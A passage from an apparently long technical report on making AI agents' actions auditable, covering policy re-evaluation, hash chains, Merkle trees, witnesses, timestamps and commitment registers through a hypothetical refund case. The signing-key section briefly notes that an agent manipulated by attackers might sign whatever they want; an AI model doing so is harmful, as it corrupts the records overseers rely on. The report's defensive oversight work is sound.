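*Reconstruction* means reading the records and putting the events in order. The reviewer learns that at 10:14:05 the harness checked the refund against version 7 and recorded the verdict "allowed". This requires only the trail, but it does not show whether the verdict was correct.

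*Re-evaluation* means applying the archived rules to the recorded inputs again. A deterministic rule, which always gives the same verdict for the same inputs, should return "allowed" for €120 every time. If it doesn't, the reviewer has the wrong version or incomplete inputs, somebody altered the record, or the rule engine malfunctioned. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that re-evaluation can also expose an engine under an attacker's control, because it will not reproduce the engine's false verdicts. Re-evaluation would not catch an engine that also falsifies the inputs. If the engine recorded a €1,200 order as €120, re-evaluation would return the same verdict.

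The log has to identify the policy engine as well as the rules, because Open Policy Agent supports two versions of its rule language, and a bundle that does not specify one gets a default that depends on how the operator started the program. Open Policy Agent's command for trying out rules does not currently verify bundle signatures, so a reviewer who uses it has to check separately that the bundle is the right one.

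Rules can also use data from outside services. If version 7 used a fraud-scoring service to score each customer, the score might be different in April. Open Policy Agent has a log field that stores the results of such calls for debugging and replay. But if this field makes an entry too large to upload, the engine removes the field and sends the rest. The reviewer can still read the decision but may not be able to recalculate it.

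*Re-running the model* means giving it the same instructions, message and tool replies, and seeing whether it proposes €120 again. It may not, even if every record is accurate, because its output varies between runs. The reviewer has to use the recorded tool replies because a live query in April would show that the shop had already refunded order 88213, and a sensible agent would refuse to refund it again.

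No log the shop keeps can ensure that a hosted model stays available and unchanged. Providers may keep patching and retraining a model after an operator deploys it, as Ojewale and colleagues note. If the provider has retired the March release, a run in April tests a different model. Even if the name stays the same, the shop can't see whether the model behind it has changed. The shop could run a fixed set of test cases on the day of deployment and repeat them at intervals, and Ojewale and colleagues include recurring checks of this kind in their monitoring records. A marked shift in the answers would suggest that something had changed, although not exactly when or what.

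The result of a re-run, whether a refusal or a €120 refund, therefore does not show whether record 3 is true.

### How four designs tie decisions to rules

Open Policy Agent is the only one of the four in wide use, and its log is a good model for simple rules. An entry holds a decision identifier, the bundle's revision, the name of the rule queried, the input, the result and the time. For the refund, the entry would include revision "7", an amount of 120 and the result "true". Anyone with the archived bundle can recalculate the result.

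The operator decides how much of this the log keeps. It can remove or overwrite sensitive fields, and the entry then lists which fields were affected. It can exclude whole classes of decision, and one documented example excludes every request that a particular rule allowed. It can also cap the number of entries per second, and the engine discards any above the cap. Open Policy Agent includes a count of dropped entries in its status reports, so a reviewer should ask for those as well. The log covers only the verdict, so other records are needed to show whether the harness obeyed it.

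Mandato goes further, at least as a design. It relies on a mandate signed by the person or company the agent acts for. The mandate lists the tools the agent may use, the limits on their parameters, the conditions and the period of validity, and identifies the agent's model version. A proxy between the agent and its tools checks every call against the mandate without using a language model. It then records which mandates and versions it applied and the result of each test, such as "amount at most €200: satisfied".

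Recalculating one of these verdicts can still take work. The record may hold sensitive values only as digests, in which case the reviewer needs the originals. A mandate can also cap the total an agent pays out in a period, and whether €120 fitted under the cap depends on what the agent had already paid in that period. Racioppi says the system is still under construction. He has a specification with more than 170 requirements and a plan to measure the delay per call, the completeness of the log and the resources needed to verify a million records, but he reports no results yet.

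In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, a central hub applies a deterministic policy to the signed statements that the agent has collected. In one example, the policy lets new software go live only if tests cover at least 80% of the code. The testing service has signed a statement that coverage is 94.2%, and an outsider can check the signature and repeat the comparison. A proof-of-concept implementation has been public since May 2026, but Salfeld-Nebgen reports no measurements of it.

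The difficulty is knowing which policy to use. As Salfeld-Nebgen describes it, a log entry contains an identifier for the intended action, its type, a signed receipt and a link to earlier entries, but no policy version. If the company later raised the threshold to 95%, a reviewer using the current policy would wrongly conclude that the release had broken the rules. Elsewhere he requires a record of the rule applied, so the gap may be in the description rather than the design. He is stricter about calculations that the agent performs itself, such as a drug dose, where the agent must prove that it ran code with a registered digest.

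Tallam's Five-Plane architecture separates the component that decides on an action from the network, identity, device and data controls that carry out the decision. It keeps policies in a versioned store and records which policy clauses led to each decision. Tallam claims that anyone can reproduce a decision from the recorded chain of authority, the action and those clauses.

That claim seems too strong. Tallam says the verdict depends on the chain of authority, the action, the whole policy and the state of the session, but the record, as defined, includes neither the session state nor a digest of the policy. The session state matters because the architecture relies on rules such as one that forbids an agent to send anything outside the company after it has read a confidential document. A reviewer who did not know about the earlier reading could calculate "allowed" for an action the system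 had refused. The reviewer also needs the whole policy, because a list of the clauses that applied does not show whether another clause should have applied.

Tallam built the core of the decision component and measured an average of 5 to 15 microseconds per decision with a policy of 32 clauses, which is fast enough to check every action. However, Tallam simulated the agent and the surrounding controls, and reported no tests that recalculated the verdict in an old record after a change of policy.

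### Rules that need judgement

Suppose version 7 also includes the instruction to "be generous with loyal customers who have had a bad experience". The digest identifies the exact wording, but no program can calculate whether €120 was generous or the experience was bad. If the model made that judgement, a reviewer can read what it wrote or ask it again, but neither verifies that the decision followed the rule.

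Racioppi avoids the problem by restricting what a mandate can contain. A mandate's conditions can test whether a value equals another, falls in a range, appears in a list, begins with certain characters or is present. In his words, such constraints bound "*authority*, not *judgment*". He plans to measure what share of pilot users' authorisation needs can be expressed this way. A shop whose policy is mostly about fairness and goodwill would get little from such mandates.

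The shop can at least separate the judgement from the calculation. A person or the model decides whether the customer had a bad experience, and the trail records the answer, who gave it and what information they had. A rule then allows up to €50 of goodwill if the answer is yes. The reviewer can recalculate the €50, but the "yes" remains an opinion even when it is signed. Salfeld-Nebgen makes the same reservation about his signed statements, noting that the hub can verify who signed one but not that it is true. If three experienced employees would disagree about whether the customer was badly treated after reading her file, the trail cannot show whether the agent followed the rule.

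## How later changes are detected and dates are proved

Record 4 links the refund of 2 March to the digest of policy version 7, but the shop keeps record 4 too. An employee who can replace that digest can make the record match any policy text. The methods for detecting such a change are much older than AI agents. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), one of several competing Internet-Drafts on records of agent actions, does not claim that chaining records, signing them or verifying them offline is new.

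### A chain of four records

If r_i is the i-th record, h_i is the digest stored with it, H is the hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end, the rule for a hash chain is:

`h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)`

The first record has no predecessor, so the format has to fix a starting value. *halo-record*, an open-source recorder for AI agents, uses 64 zeros.

The table applies the rule to the first four records of the refund, with invented and shortened digests. An employee has changed the price in record 2 from €120 to €150.

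| Record | Content | Stored digest | Digest recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer's request | 5c07 | 5c07 |
| 2 | The order data, with the altered price | a91e | 03bd |
| 3 | The proposal to refund €120 | 77f2 | e648 |
| 4 | The rule check under policy version 7 | 1db5 | 9a30 |

A reviewer recomputes the digests in order, starting with record 1, whose digest is 5c07 and matches the stored value. Hashing 5c07 together with the altered record 2 gives 03bd, but the file contains a91e, so the check fails. If the employee overwrites a91e with 03bd, record 2 passes but record 3 fails, because its stored digest was computed from a91e. Deleting record 2 or swapping it with record 3 would also make the check fail.

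The check works only if the reviewer hashes exactly the same bytes as the harness did. Two programs can save the same record with its fields in different orders, which would change the digest. *halo-record* therefore converts each record to a standard form, defined in RFC 8785, before hashing it with SHA-256. A check can also fail when nobody has altered the record, for example because the checking program is outdated. *waxseal*, a small logging tool, therefore reports a record that it cannot check as "unverifiable", and reserves "broken" for gaps in the numbering, wrong links and wrong digests.

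### Rewriting the chain and cutting it short

The employee can still hide the edit by replacing all the digests from record 2 onwards. This requires no secret, and an ordinary computer can rehash a year of the shop's records within minutes. The rewritten chain ends in 9a30 and passes every check.

Removing records from the end of the chain is even easier. Without record 4, the first three records still fit together and end in 77f2, and nothing in them indicates that a fourth existed. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) describes software that filters what an AI assistant sees on a shared screen. The paper acknowledges that the software's hash-chained list reveals changes to the entries it still holds, but not the loss of entries from the end.

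Sellers of such logs sometimes overlook the first problem. According to the documentation of *halo-record*, a chain held by the operator proves that nobody edited or reordered its records, yet the operator could delete a bad day and "re-seal" the chain. When the tool's author, brian_kuan, presented it on the forum Hacker News in July 2026 (*Show HN*), a reader asked why the operator couldn't edit a record and re-seal the chain in the same way. The operator can do this, but Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, repeated the original claim a month later.

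A chain on its own reveals accidental changes, and deliberate ones if the person didn't recompute the digests that follow. To catch someone who did recompute them, a reviewer needs a copy of the old final digest, 1db5, kept somewhere the shop can't change it.

### Signatures and who should hold the key

If the shop signs the final digest, an employee who can edit the file but has no access to the signing key can no longer hide the change, because they can't sign 9a30. Sharif's format requires the chain but makes signatures optional.

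The protection depends on who holds the key. An agent that attackers have manipulated might sign whatever they want, so neither the agent nor the tools it can use should have access to the key. The harness is also a poor place for it, because it writes the records. A separate signing service run by different staff is better. It stores the last digest it signed and rejects any new digest that does not extend the same trail.

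Even so, the shop controls that service, so the shop can rewrite the trail and sign it again. Its signature shows only that it vouches for this version. The signature is still useful to an outsider because the shop cannot easily disown it. If a customer has a signed statement that the trail had four records and ended in 1db5, and a regulator has a signed statement that it had four records and ended in 9a30, the two statements prove that the shop vouched for two different histories.

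A thief who steals the key could sign altered versions of old records. The shop can limit the damage by changing keys regularly and destroying the old ones, so that a thief who breaks in during April has no key from March. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) call the goal of such schemes forward integrity, which means that changes to events from before the break-in remain detectable, although the intruder can do anything with later ones. They consider this too weak because it assumes that the party keeping the log was initially honest, so they design their own log to work without trusting the operator at any time.

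Some tools replace signatures with HMACs, which are digests computed with a secret key. Microsoft's *Audit Logging & Compliance*, a tutorial for its open-source agent toolkit, shows how to save entries to a file with a hash chain and an HMAC. The same key creates and checks an HMAC, so an auditor needs the key to check entries and could then use it to forge them. HMACs therefore help the operator detect an intruder's changes, but do little for a customer who distrusts the operator. Microsoft's code also computes a single digest over all entries, which outsiders can use, and Microsoft advises publishing it for external auditors.

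The tutorial shows how to store the log in a database, but developers shouldn't copy its example unchanged. The example's integrity check is a placeholder that always returns "valid". The example also saves each entry's digest without the previous digest or the entry's data, so a reviewer would struggle to recalculate the digests from the database.

### Merkle trees

A reviewer checking one record of a hash chain against the latest digest needs every later record, or at least their digests. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining digests in pairs. Suppose the entire trail consists of the seven records of the refund and an eighth, the bank's notice of 11 March that it has paid.

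```
                        R8
              /                    \
          H1234                    H5678
         /     \                  /     \
      H12       H34            H56       H78
     /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
    L1   L2   L3   L4        L5   L6   L7   L8
```

L1 is the digest of record 1, H12 is the digest of L1 and L2 joined together, and so on up to the root, R8. Changing any record changes every digest on the path above it, including the root.

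Suppose the reviewer has R8 from a reliable source and wants to know whether record 5, the payment order, was in the trail. The shop provides record 5 and an *inclusion proof*, which consists of three digests: L6, H78 and H1234. The reviewer then does the following:

1. Hash record 5 to get L5.
2. Hash L5 with L6 to get H56.
3. Hash H56 with H78 to get H5678.
4. Hash H1234 with H5678, and compare the result with R8.

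If they match, record 5 was in the trail when somebody computed R8. The shop can't construct a different payment order and three digests that lead to the same root unless it breaks the hash function. The reviewer sees only digests of the other records, but if the contents of those records are short or predictable, the digests must be salted to keep them private.

A *consistency proof* shows that a later trail contains the whole of an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. On the evening of 2 March, the trail had seven records. Record 7 had no partner yet, so the root was:

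`R7 = H(H1234 || H(H56 || L7))`

On 11 March the shop adds record 8. The new root is:

`R8 = H(H1234 || H(H56 || H(L7 || L8)))`

A reviewer who has both roots asks the shop for the digests H1234, H56, L7 and L8. The first three have to produce R7, and all four have to produce R8. If the shop had edited record 2 in the meantime, H1234 would have changed, and no four digests could produce both roots. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling for public logs of website certificates, gives the rules for both calculations. It also specifies one byte to put in front of a record before hashing and a different byte to put in front of a pair of digests, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as a record.

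Doubling the number of records adds only one digest to an inclusion proof. For a million records, an inclusion proof needs 20 digests, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, and a consistency proof needs at most 21. In a hash chain of the same size, a proof for a randomly chosen record would include about half a million digests on average, or 16 megabytes.

### Tree and chain compared

In 2009, Crosby and Wallach tested a tree of this kind on 80 million log events. They collected four million events from 13 servers in their department over 106 hours and replayed them 20 times. The table's figures for the tree were measured, but those for the chain were calculated because Crosby and Wallach did not run a chain. The 40 megabytes is based on their digest size of 20 bytes.

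| Task | Hash chain | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that a random event is among 80 million | About 40 million digests, or 800 MB | 3,100 bytes |
| Prove consistency between two states of the log, two million events apart | About two million digests, or 40 MB | About 2,500 bytes |
| Work needed to add an event | The same however long the log | Grows with the logarithm of the log's length |

Their proofs are longer than the 640 bytes above partly because every digest comes with labels for searching. The tree added 13.6 gigabytes to a 14.0-gigabyte log, nearly doubling the storage. The program added 1,750 events per second on a desktop computer from 2007 and spent 83% of that time on signatures. Moving the signatures to other machines would raise the rate to 10,500 events per second. The program produced 8,600 proofs per second for recent events but only 32 per second for random old ones, because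 the computer had to fetch their digests from disk.

The chain has the advantage only when adding events. Crosby and Wallach argue that it loses this advantage once somebody audits the log, and that audits are necessary because an operator who knows that nobody will check a particular digest can change the records under it. They require only that each digest has some chance of being audited and that at least one auditor is honest, so auditors don't each have to check everything.

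A chain would be enough for the hypothetical shop, because it writes only about 7,000 records a day, or 3.6 megabytes, and an auditor can download them all. A tree becomes worthwhile when many people each want to check one record, for instance if the shop sends every customer a proof that her refund is in the trail.

A tree can also prove that a list of search results is complete. Crosby and Wallach attach a label to every digest in the tree, such as the largest amount among the records below it, and include the labels in the hashing. Suppose an auditor asks for all refunds above €150. The shop returns them with the labelled digests of the branches it left out, and the labels show that no amount in those branches exceeds €150. The proof covers only refunds the harness recorded, and it relies on the harness having labelled them with the right amounts.

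### Checkpoints and witnesses

All these proofs require a root or final digest that the shop cannot replace. A checkpoint provides one. It contains the number of records and the latest digest, and the shop signs it and gives it to a witness, a party outside the shop's control. If the shop does this every evening at six, the checkpoint for 2 March contains "7 records" and R7.

In April, the reviewer gets this checkpoint from the witness and asks the shop for a consistency proof. If anyone has altered one of the seven records, the shop can't produce a valid proof. If the shop has cut the trail to five records, the reviewer can tell from the checkpoint's count of seven. The method also works with a hash chain, where the reviewer recomputes the first seven digests and compares the seventh with the one in the checkpoint. The witness never sees the records, and the count, digest and signature total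 only about 100 bytes.

For nearly eight hours on 2 March, from 10:14 to 18:00, the shop could have rewritten the refund's records without a trace. Hourly checkpoints would cut this window to less than an hour. The shop might also stop sending checkpoints after an embarrassing day, but brian_kuan points out that a customer expecting them on a schedule would notice. He admits the system works only if customers or regulators demand it.

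*halo-record* can send such checkpoints, each with a record count and a final digest, and later compares the trail with them. Its documentation calls the result a "completeness verdict", which overstates what it proves. A witness's checkpoints can show that no record they cover has since disappeared, but they can't reveal an action that the harness never recorded.

It is also unclear who would act as the witness. The operator can run its own witness, but its customers have no reason to trust it. According to Zorz, Kuan plans to fund the project through a hosted witness service, and the project's users so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. One commenter on Hacker News said the main difficulty was the lack of a well-known witness. Kuan agreed and asked whether an audit firm or a standards body might take the role. An audit firm seems the natural choice because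 it already holds evidence about clients who pay it, though the payment gives it a reason to be lenient.

### Different histories for different readers

A dishonest shop could keep two trails. In the one for the customer, the reply of 2 March promises payment within ten days, and in the one for the regulator it promises payment within five. Each trail grows normally and each reader receives valid consistency proofs, so they can detect the fraud only by comparing checkpoints. If their signed checkpoints for seven records have different roots, they have proof that the shop cheated.

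Crosby and Wallach suggest that readers pass on every checkpoint they receive to several auditors, or that the operator publish its checkpoints where everyone sees the same ones. A witness can also require a consistency proof for each new checkpoint and countersign only those that pass. Readers who accept only countersigned checkpoints can't end up with different histories unless the witness makes a mistake or helps the operator deceive them.

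Operators can also act as witnesses for each other. Maniatis and Baker proposed in *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (2002) that services that don't trust one another link their histories. Each day, the shop might add its bank's latest digest to its own trail, and the bank might add the shop's. To change last month's records without detection, the shop would then have to get the bank to rewrite its own history too.

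### Certificate Transparency

The largest system built on these ideas, Certificate Transparency, protects websites. A browser verifies that it has reached a bank's real site by checking the site's certificate, which is issued by a certification authority. A criminal who tricks or hacks an authority can obtain a valid certificate for the bank's address. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs, where the bank can look for any it didn't request.

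In the design by Laurie and colleagues, a log that accepts a certificate returns a signed timestamp, and browsers can refuse certificates without one. Anyone with a signed timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof. If the log can't provide it, the log has violated its commitment to record the certificate. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can still show different histories to different readers, and that the specification doesn't include methods for detecting this. Users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted party.

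The system is moving to a new log design. Let's Encrypt, a free certification authority, also runs some of the logs. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) announced that Let's Encrypt would stop writing to its logs of the original design on 30 November 2025 and shut them down on 28 February 2026. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists them as former logs, along with two production logs, Sycamore and Willow, that use the newer design, called Static CT. In November 2025, DeBlasio (2025), of Google's browser team, cited the "rapid adoption" of the new design in *Discussion* and proposed that Chrome stop requiring at least one log of the old kind for each certificate.

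Cost was one reason for the change. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* reports that Tuscolo, the first log of the new design, costs about $10,000 a year to run, and that the design makes logs easier to copy and cache. Let's Encrypt put the cost of its old logs at "approaching seven figures" a year, according to MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency*. MerkleMap, which refuses to support the new design, thinks this is far too high and estimates $100,000 to $200,000 on rented servers. Neither side has published full accounts. Reading the logs also takes resources; the monitoring company SSLMate keeps a 51-terabyte database of every log's contents, according to *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again*.

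An agent operator's checkpoints would cost a tiny fraction of this, because a witness stores no records. The incentive is harder to copy. Authorities log their certificates because browsers may reject unlogged ones, and website owners look for certificates they didn't order because a false one could harm them. Customers accept a €120 refund whether or not it has an inclusion proof. They also can't check the shop's records for irregularities, as the bank can check certificates, because the records are confidential. A buyer with enough influence, such as a large company choosing an agent vendor, could require checkpoints in the contract.

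### Proving a date

The times in the shop's trail come from the harness's clock, which the shop can set as it likes. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta addressed this kind of problem in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). The simplest solution is to send each document to a service that keeps a copy and notes the date, but then the service can read everything and might accept a bribe to backdate a document. In their design, the client sends only a digest. They proposed two defences against backdating:

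- The service includes data from the previous certificate in each new one, so to insert a false certificate later it would have to change certificates that other clients already hold.
- The document's own digest determines which other clients must confirm the date, so a cheat can't choose cooperative ones.

The usual protocol today, RFC 3161, is simpler and depends more on trust. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, define an exchange with a timestamping authority:

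1. The shop sends a digest, for instance of the evening's checkpoint, usually with a random number to identify the request.
2. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result with a key that it uses only for this purpose, and returns it as a token. It may check the digest's length but nothing else about it.
3. The shop verifies the signature, the digest and the random number, then stores the token.

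The token shows that the data existed before the stated time. One token for a checkpoint dates all the records it covers, so the shop doesn't need one for each refund. The token doesn't identify who requested it. It can also settle disputes about signatures. If the shop revokes its signing key in April and claims that a thief had been using it since then, a token dated 2 March for a signature shows that the signature was made before the claimed misuse.

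Two timestamp tokens from the same authority show which came first only if their times differ by more than their margins of error combined. Tokens stamped 10:14:05 and 10:14:06, each accurate to within one second, don't meet that condition. An authority can avoid this problem by guaranteeing the order of its tokens.

If someone steals the authority's key, its old tokens can no longer be trusted either, because the thief can create backdated ones that look the same. Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities, or having the authority keep a record of every token it issues. Keys also become less secure with age, so anyone who needs to prove a date many years later should have old tokens stamped again while their keys are still secure.

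A record can be older than its timestamp. Suppose the shop requires a supervisor to review every refund above €200, and the supervisor signs fifty blank approvals on Monday to save time. The harness uses one on Thursday and has it timestamped. The timestamp correctly shows that the approval existed by Thursday, but not that the supervisor signed it on Monday. To catch this, the shop can require each approval to include a fresh public random value, an unpredictable number that an outside service publishes at fixed intervals. An approval that contains Thursday's 10:14 value can't have been signed on Monday. If its timestamp is 10:15, the supervisor signed it between 10:14 and 10:15.

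The shop chooses the random number in the timestamp request, and the number only identifies the authority's reply, so it can't show the earliest time the record could have been made. Even a public value gives an earliest date only for the final version, because the supervisor could have written the text on Monday and added the value on Thursday. The two dates also don't show that the content is true, since a false record can carry both.

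### Write-once storage, a witness or a blockchain

Operators that don't want to rely on their own good behaviour can buy storage that blocks changes and deletions until a set date, and some laws regulate its use. Crosby and Wallach object that such devices are secure only if they work correctly, which an outsider can't check from the records. An operator could also prepare a false trail elsewhere and write only that one to the device. But this storage does preserve the contents of the trail, unlike a witness, which holds only digests.

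The table compares the costs for the hypothetical shop. The storage cost is a rough estimate based on the $0.115 per gigabyte per month that MerkleMap quotes for Amazon's database storage. The blockchain costs are for one checkpoint a day, at the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed for Agent Flight Recorder.

| Method | Cost per year | Who must be trusted | What is left if the shop destroys its own copy |
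|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Under $2 for a year's records | The storage provider, and whoever can close the account | The full records |
| Outside witness | About 37 kilobytes of data; no established price | The witness, not to help the shop or lose the checkpoints | Counts and digests |
| Public blockchain | About $0.84 on a cheap secondary network, $2,500 on Ethereum's main one | No single company, but most of the computing power or money behind the network has to be honest | Digests |

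A blockchain gives all readers the same list of digests without anyone having to choose a witness. But readers need to know which account on the blockchain belongs to the shop. A shop with two accounts could publish a different history under each and give one address to the customer and the other to the regulator. The shop's contracts should therefore name the account.

*waxseal* lets operators lodge the final digest with a timestamping authority, in a Git repository, or through OpenTimestamps, which combines many users' digests into one blockchain entry. The Git option is the weakest if the operator owns the repository, because the owner can usually rewrite its history.

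For a shop of this size, a sensible combination would be write-once storage, a timestamp on each evening's checkpoint, and one witness that the customers accept. The storage keeps the records available, and the witness makes it hard to replace them. A blockchain is worth considering if the shop and its customers can't agree on a witness.

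## Keeping stated commitments apart from delivered outcomes

Checkpoints and timestamps show that the shop hasn't changed a record since writing it, but they don't help if the shop records the promise only after it knows the result. This could easily happen if a customer-service system tracked each refund in one editable row. On 2 March, the row for order 88213 shows €120, due on 7 March, with the status "open". On 9 March, the shop loads version 8 of its policy, and the software recalculates the due dates of all open refunds, changing this one to 12 March. The bank pays on 11 March, an employee closes the case, and the software marks it "paid on time".

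Nobody lied, but the row no longer records the five-day promise. If the harness copies the row into the audit trail when the case closes, the hash chain will protect the wrong due date.

### Two registers and a link

The shop can prevent this by keeping promises and results in two separate append-only registers, joined by link records. No published standard appears to set out exactly this design, which combines append-only storage with older research on promises between software agents. For the refund, the records could look like this.

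| Record | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment C-1 | Who promises, and to whom | The shop, to the customer in case 4471 |
| | What | €120 to the account on order 88213 |
| | Condition | The agent grants the refund (met on 2 March) |
| | By when | End of 7 March 2026 |
| | How to measure it | The date on which the bank books the payment |
| | Policy version | 7, digest 3fa9 |
| | Made; recorded | 2 March, 10:14:09; the same |
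| Outcome O-1 | What the observer saw | €120 paid, request key 4471-A, bank reference B-90318 |
| | Observer | The bank |
| | Happened; recorded | 11 March; 11 March |
| Link L-1 | What it joins, and why | O-1 to C-1, through request key 4471-A |

The link is a separate record because promises and payments don't always match one to one. The bank might pay two refunds in one transfer, or one refund in two instalments. If an employee links the wrong payment, a new link can supersede the old one without changing the promise or payment records. The link should use an identifier that both sides recorded before any dispute. Otherwise the shop could match C-1 with some other €120 payment that reached the same customer on 5 March.

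None of these records has a field for the status. Software computes it from the records whenever somebody asks:

- **Pending:** the deadline has not passed, and no linked outcome fulfils the promise yet.
- **Kept:** a linked outcome fulfils the promise and happened by the deadline.
- **Broken:** the deadline passed without such an outcome.
- **Withdrawn:** a withdrawal record, made while the promise was pending, ended it.
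- **Replaced:** a new commitment record, made while the promise was pending, supersedes it.

An employee who wants the promise to look kept would therefore have to add a false outcome, with an observer and a date that a reviewer can check, rather than just type "kept".

To change a promise, the shop adds a new commitment record that identifies the old one and gives a reason. The old record stays in the register. The shop must make the change while the promise is pending, because otherwise it could replace promises it had already broken.

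### Debtors, creditors and the right to cancel

The theory behind this design comes from research on multiagent systems, in which independent agents deal with one another. An agent can be a program, a person or an organisation, so the shop and the customer are both agents. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p). The debtor x owes the creditor y the condition p, and G is the group whose norms apply and which settles their disputes. For the refund, x is the shop, y is the customer, p is the payment of €120, and G might be an arbitration scheme that covers both.

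Singh insists that the condition p be judged objectively, by what happened in the world and not by what the debtor believes. A debtor can create or cancel a commitment just by saying so, but can fulfil one that way only if it was a promise to say something. The two registers therefore leave out any status field that the shop can fill in, because it would let the shop fulfil its promises just by declaring them fulfilled.

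Singh lists six things that can happen to a commitment. It can be created or fulfilled. The debtor can *cancel* it, subject to the group's rules, and the creditor or the group can *release* the debtor from it. Someone else can take over as debtor (*delegate*) or as creditor (*assign*). If the shop hands its refunds to a payment company that becomes responsible for them, the register needs a new commitment record with that company as the debtor.

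Cancellation and release would both appear as "withdrawn" in a simple register, although they are very different for the customer. She may have asked for a replacement item instead of the money, or the shop may have announced that it would not pay. The withdrawal record should therefore include who ended the promise. Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh (2013), in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, also distinguish between cancellations, some of which merely terminate a commitment and some of which violate it. A sensible dividing line for the shop is whether the customer has already done her part. Once she has sent the goods back, a cancellation should count as a broken promise. (Their diagram also has a state called "pending", but it means that somebody has suspended the commitment.)

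A promise to pay also differs from a later claim to have paid. Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, distinguishes practical commitments, which are obligations to bring something about, from dialectical commitments, which are positions on supposed facts. "We will pay by 7 March" is a practical commitment and belongs in the commitment register. "We paid on time" is a dialectical commitment, which a reviewer has to check against the outcome register.

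### How Cupid computes the state of a promise

The 1999 theory leaves out time for simplicity, so it has no deadlines. Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, add them in a language for describing commitments. Each description has up to three parts: the event c that creates the commitment, the condition r that makes it binding, and the event u that fulfils it. The states follow from these:

```
created    = c
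detached   = c and r
discharged = (c and u) or (r and u)
expired    = c except r
violated   = (c and r) except u
```

"Detached" means that the condition has been met and the debtor has to perform. "X except Y" selects the cases in which X happened but the matching Y did not happen within its time limit. Each line is a query that an ordinary database can run over its tables of orders, payments and other events. The database has no table of kept or broken promises. Chopra and Singh contrast this with an earlier system that inserts commitments into a database and later deletes them, which makes it unclear how anyone could find out afterwards which ones the debtor had violated.

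In Cupid's notation, the refund promise could look like this, with time in whole days:

```
commitment RefundInTime shop to customer
create RefundGranted
discharge Payment [ , RefundGranted + 6]
where amountPaid >= amountGranted
```

The promise has no detach clause because it is unconditional once the agent has granted the refund. The rule uses 6 rather than 5 because Cupid's time intervals exclude their end point. With a 5, the database would count a payment on 7 March as late. This mistake is easy to make when translating a policy into such a rule, and it would make hundreds of on-time refunds appear as broken promises.

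The payment of 11 March falls outside the interval, so it does not discharge the commitment. The violation is dated 8 March, when the last permitted day was over, and no later payment removes it. Because the violation has its own date, other promises can refer to it. In one of Chopra and Singh's examples, a merchant who fails to ship within five days of payment must refund 110% of the price within nine days of the violation. The shop could similarly promise €5 for every late refund, due a week after the missed deadline.

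Cupid also has an expired state, which the two registers lack, for commitments whose condition isn't met in time. For example, a shop's promise to refund goods returned within 14 days expires if the customer keeps them. A shop that registers conditional promises would need a sixth status, such as "lapsed", for those that expire, because it has neither kept nor broken them.

Chopra and Singh prove that a Cupid query always returns a finite result if the stored data are finite. In 2015 they had not finished the program that generates the queries or studied how fast the queries run. They also left out cancellation and release for brevity, so the published language has no equivalent of the rules for "withdrawn" and "replaced". Each query runs on one party's database, so the shop and the customer can compute different states if only the shop has received the bank's notice.

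### When it happened and when the shop recorded it

Cupid stores one time for each event and assumes the event is known as soon as it happens. In practice, news of a payment can arrive days later. Suppose another customer's refund was also due on 7 March. The bank paid it on 6 March, but a fault delayed the bank's notice until 10 March. On 9 March, an employee saw no record of the payment, apologised to the customer and sent a €5 voucher. Whether the promise appears broken on 9 March depends on which records the reviewer uses.

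| Question | Records to include | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What could the employee have known on 9 March? | Those recorded by 9 March | Broken |
| What was true on 9 March? | All those recorded up to today | Kept |

If the register stored only the payment date, the employee would seem to have ignored a payment already on file. If it stored only the recording date, the payment would seem three days late. Database specialists call a store with both dates bitemporal.

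Storing both the date a policy takes effect and the date it was recorded also makes backdating visible. A company may have good reasons to adopt a policy on 9 March that applies from 1 March, and the record can show this. But a company could also write the policy on 9 March and claim to have written it on 1 March. The recording date must therefore be based on something the company can't set, such as a checkpoint filed with a witness.

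### The verdict on the refund

The reviewer can now settle the case by computing the status of C-1 for several days.

| Evening of | Relevant records | Status of C-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | C-1 | Pending |
| 9 March | C-1; version 8 in force since that day | Broken since the end of 7 March |
| 11 March | C-1, O-1 and L-1 | Broken; paid four days late |

The shop therefore broke its promise. Applying version 8 retroactively would make the payment look a day early, but C-1 cites version 7, and no commitment record supports using version 8 instead. Even if version 8 had expressly covered refunds already granted, it would have come too late to change this promise, which was no longer pending on 9 March.

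The customer's consent could have changed the result, depending on when she gave it. If she had agreed on 5 March to wait until 12 March, the shop would have added a new commitment, C-2. C-1 would have the status "replaced" and C-2 "kept". If she had agreed on 10 March, C-2 would still count as kept, but C-1 would remain broken, and the shop would have to include it in any figure for late refunds.

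### Reilly's register of AI systems

*Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) applies some of the same ideas to statements about whole AI systems. It is an Internet-Draft from a consulting company, still in its first version, dated 16 August 2026. Its register is an inventory of systems and explicitly doesn't log individual decisions. The refund agent would have one main entry giving its purpose, model, degree of human oversight and, ideally, the actions it may take without confirmation, which here are refunds of up to €200.

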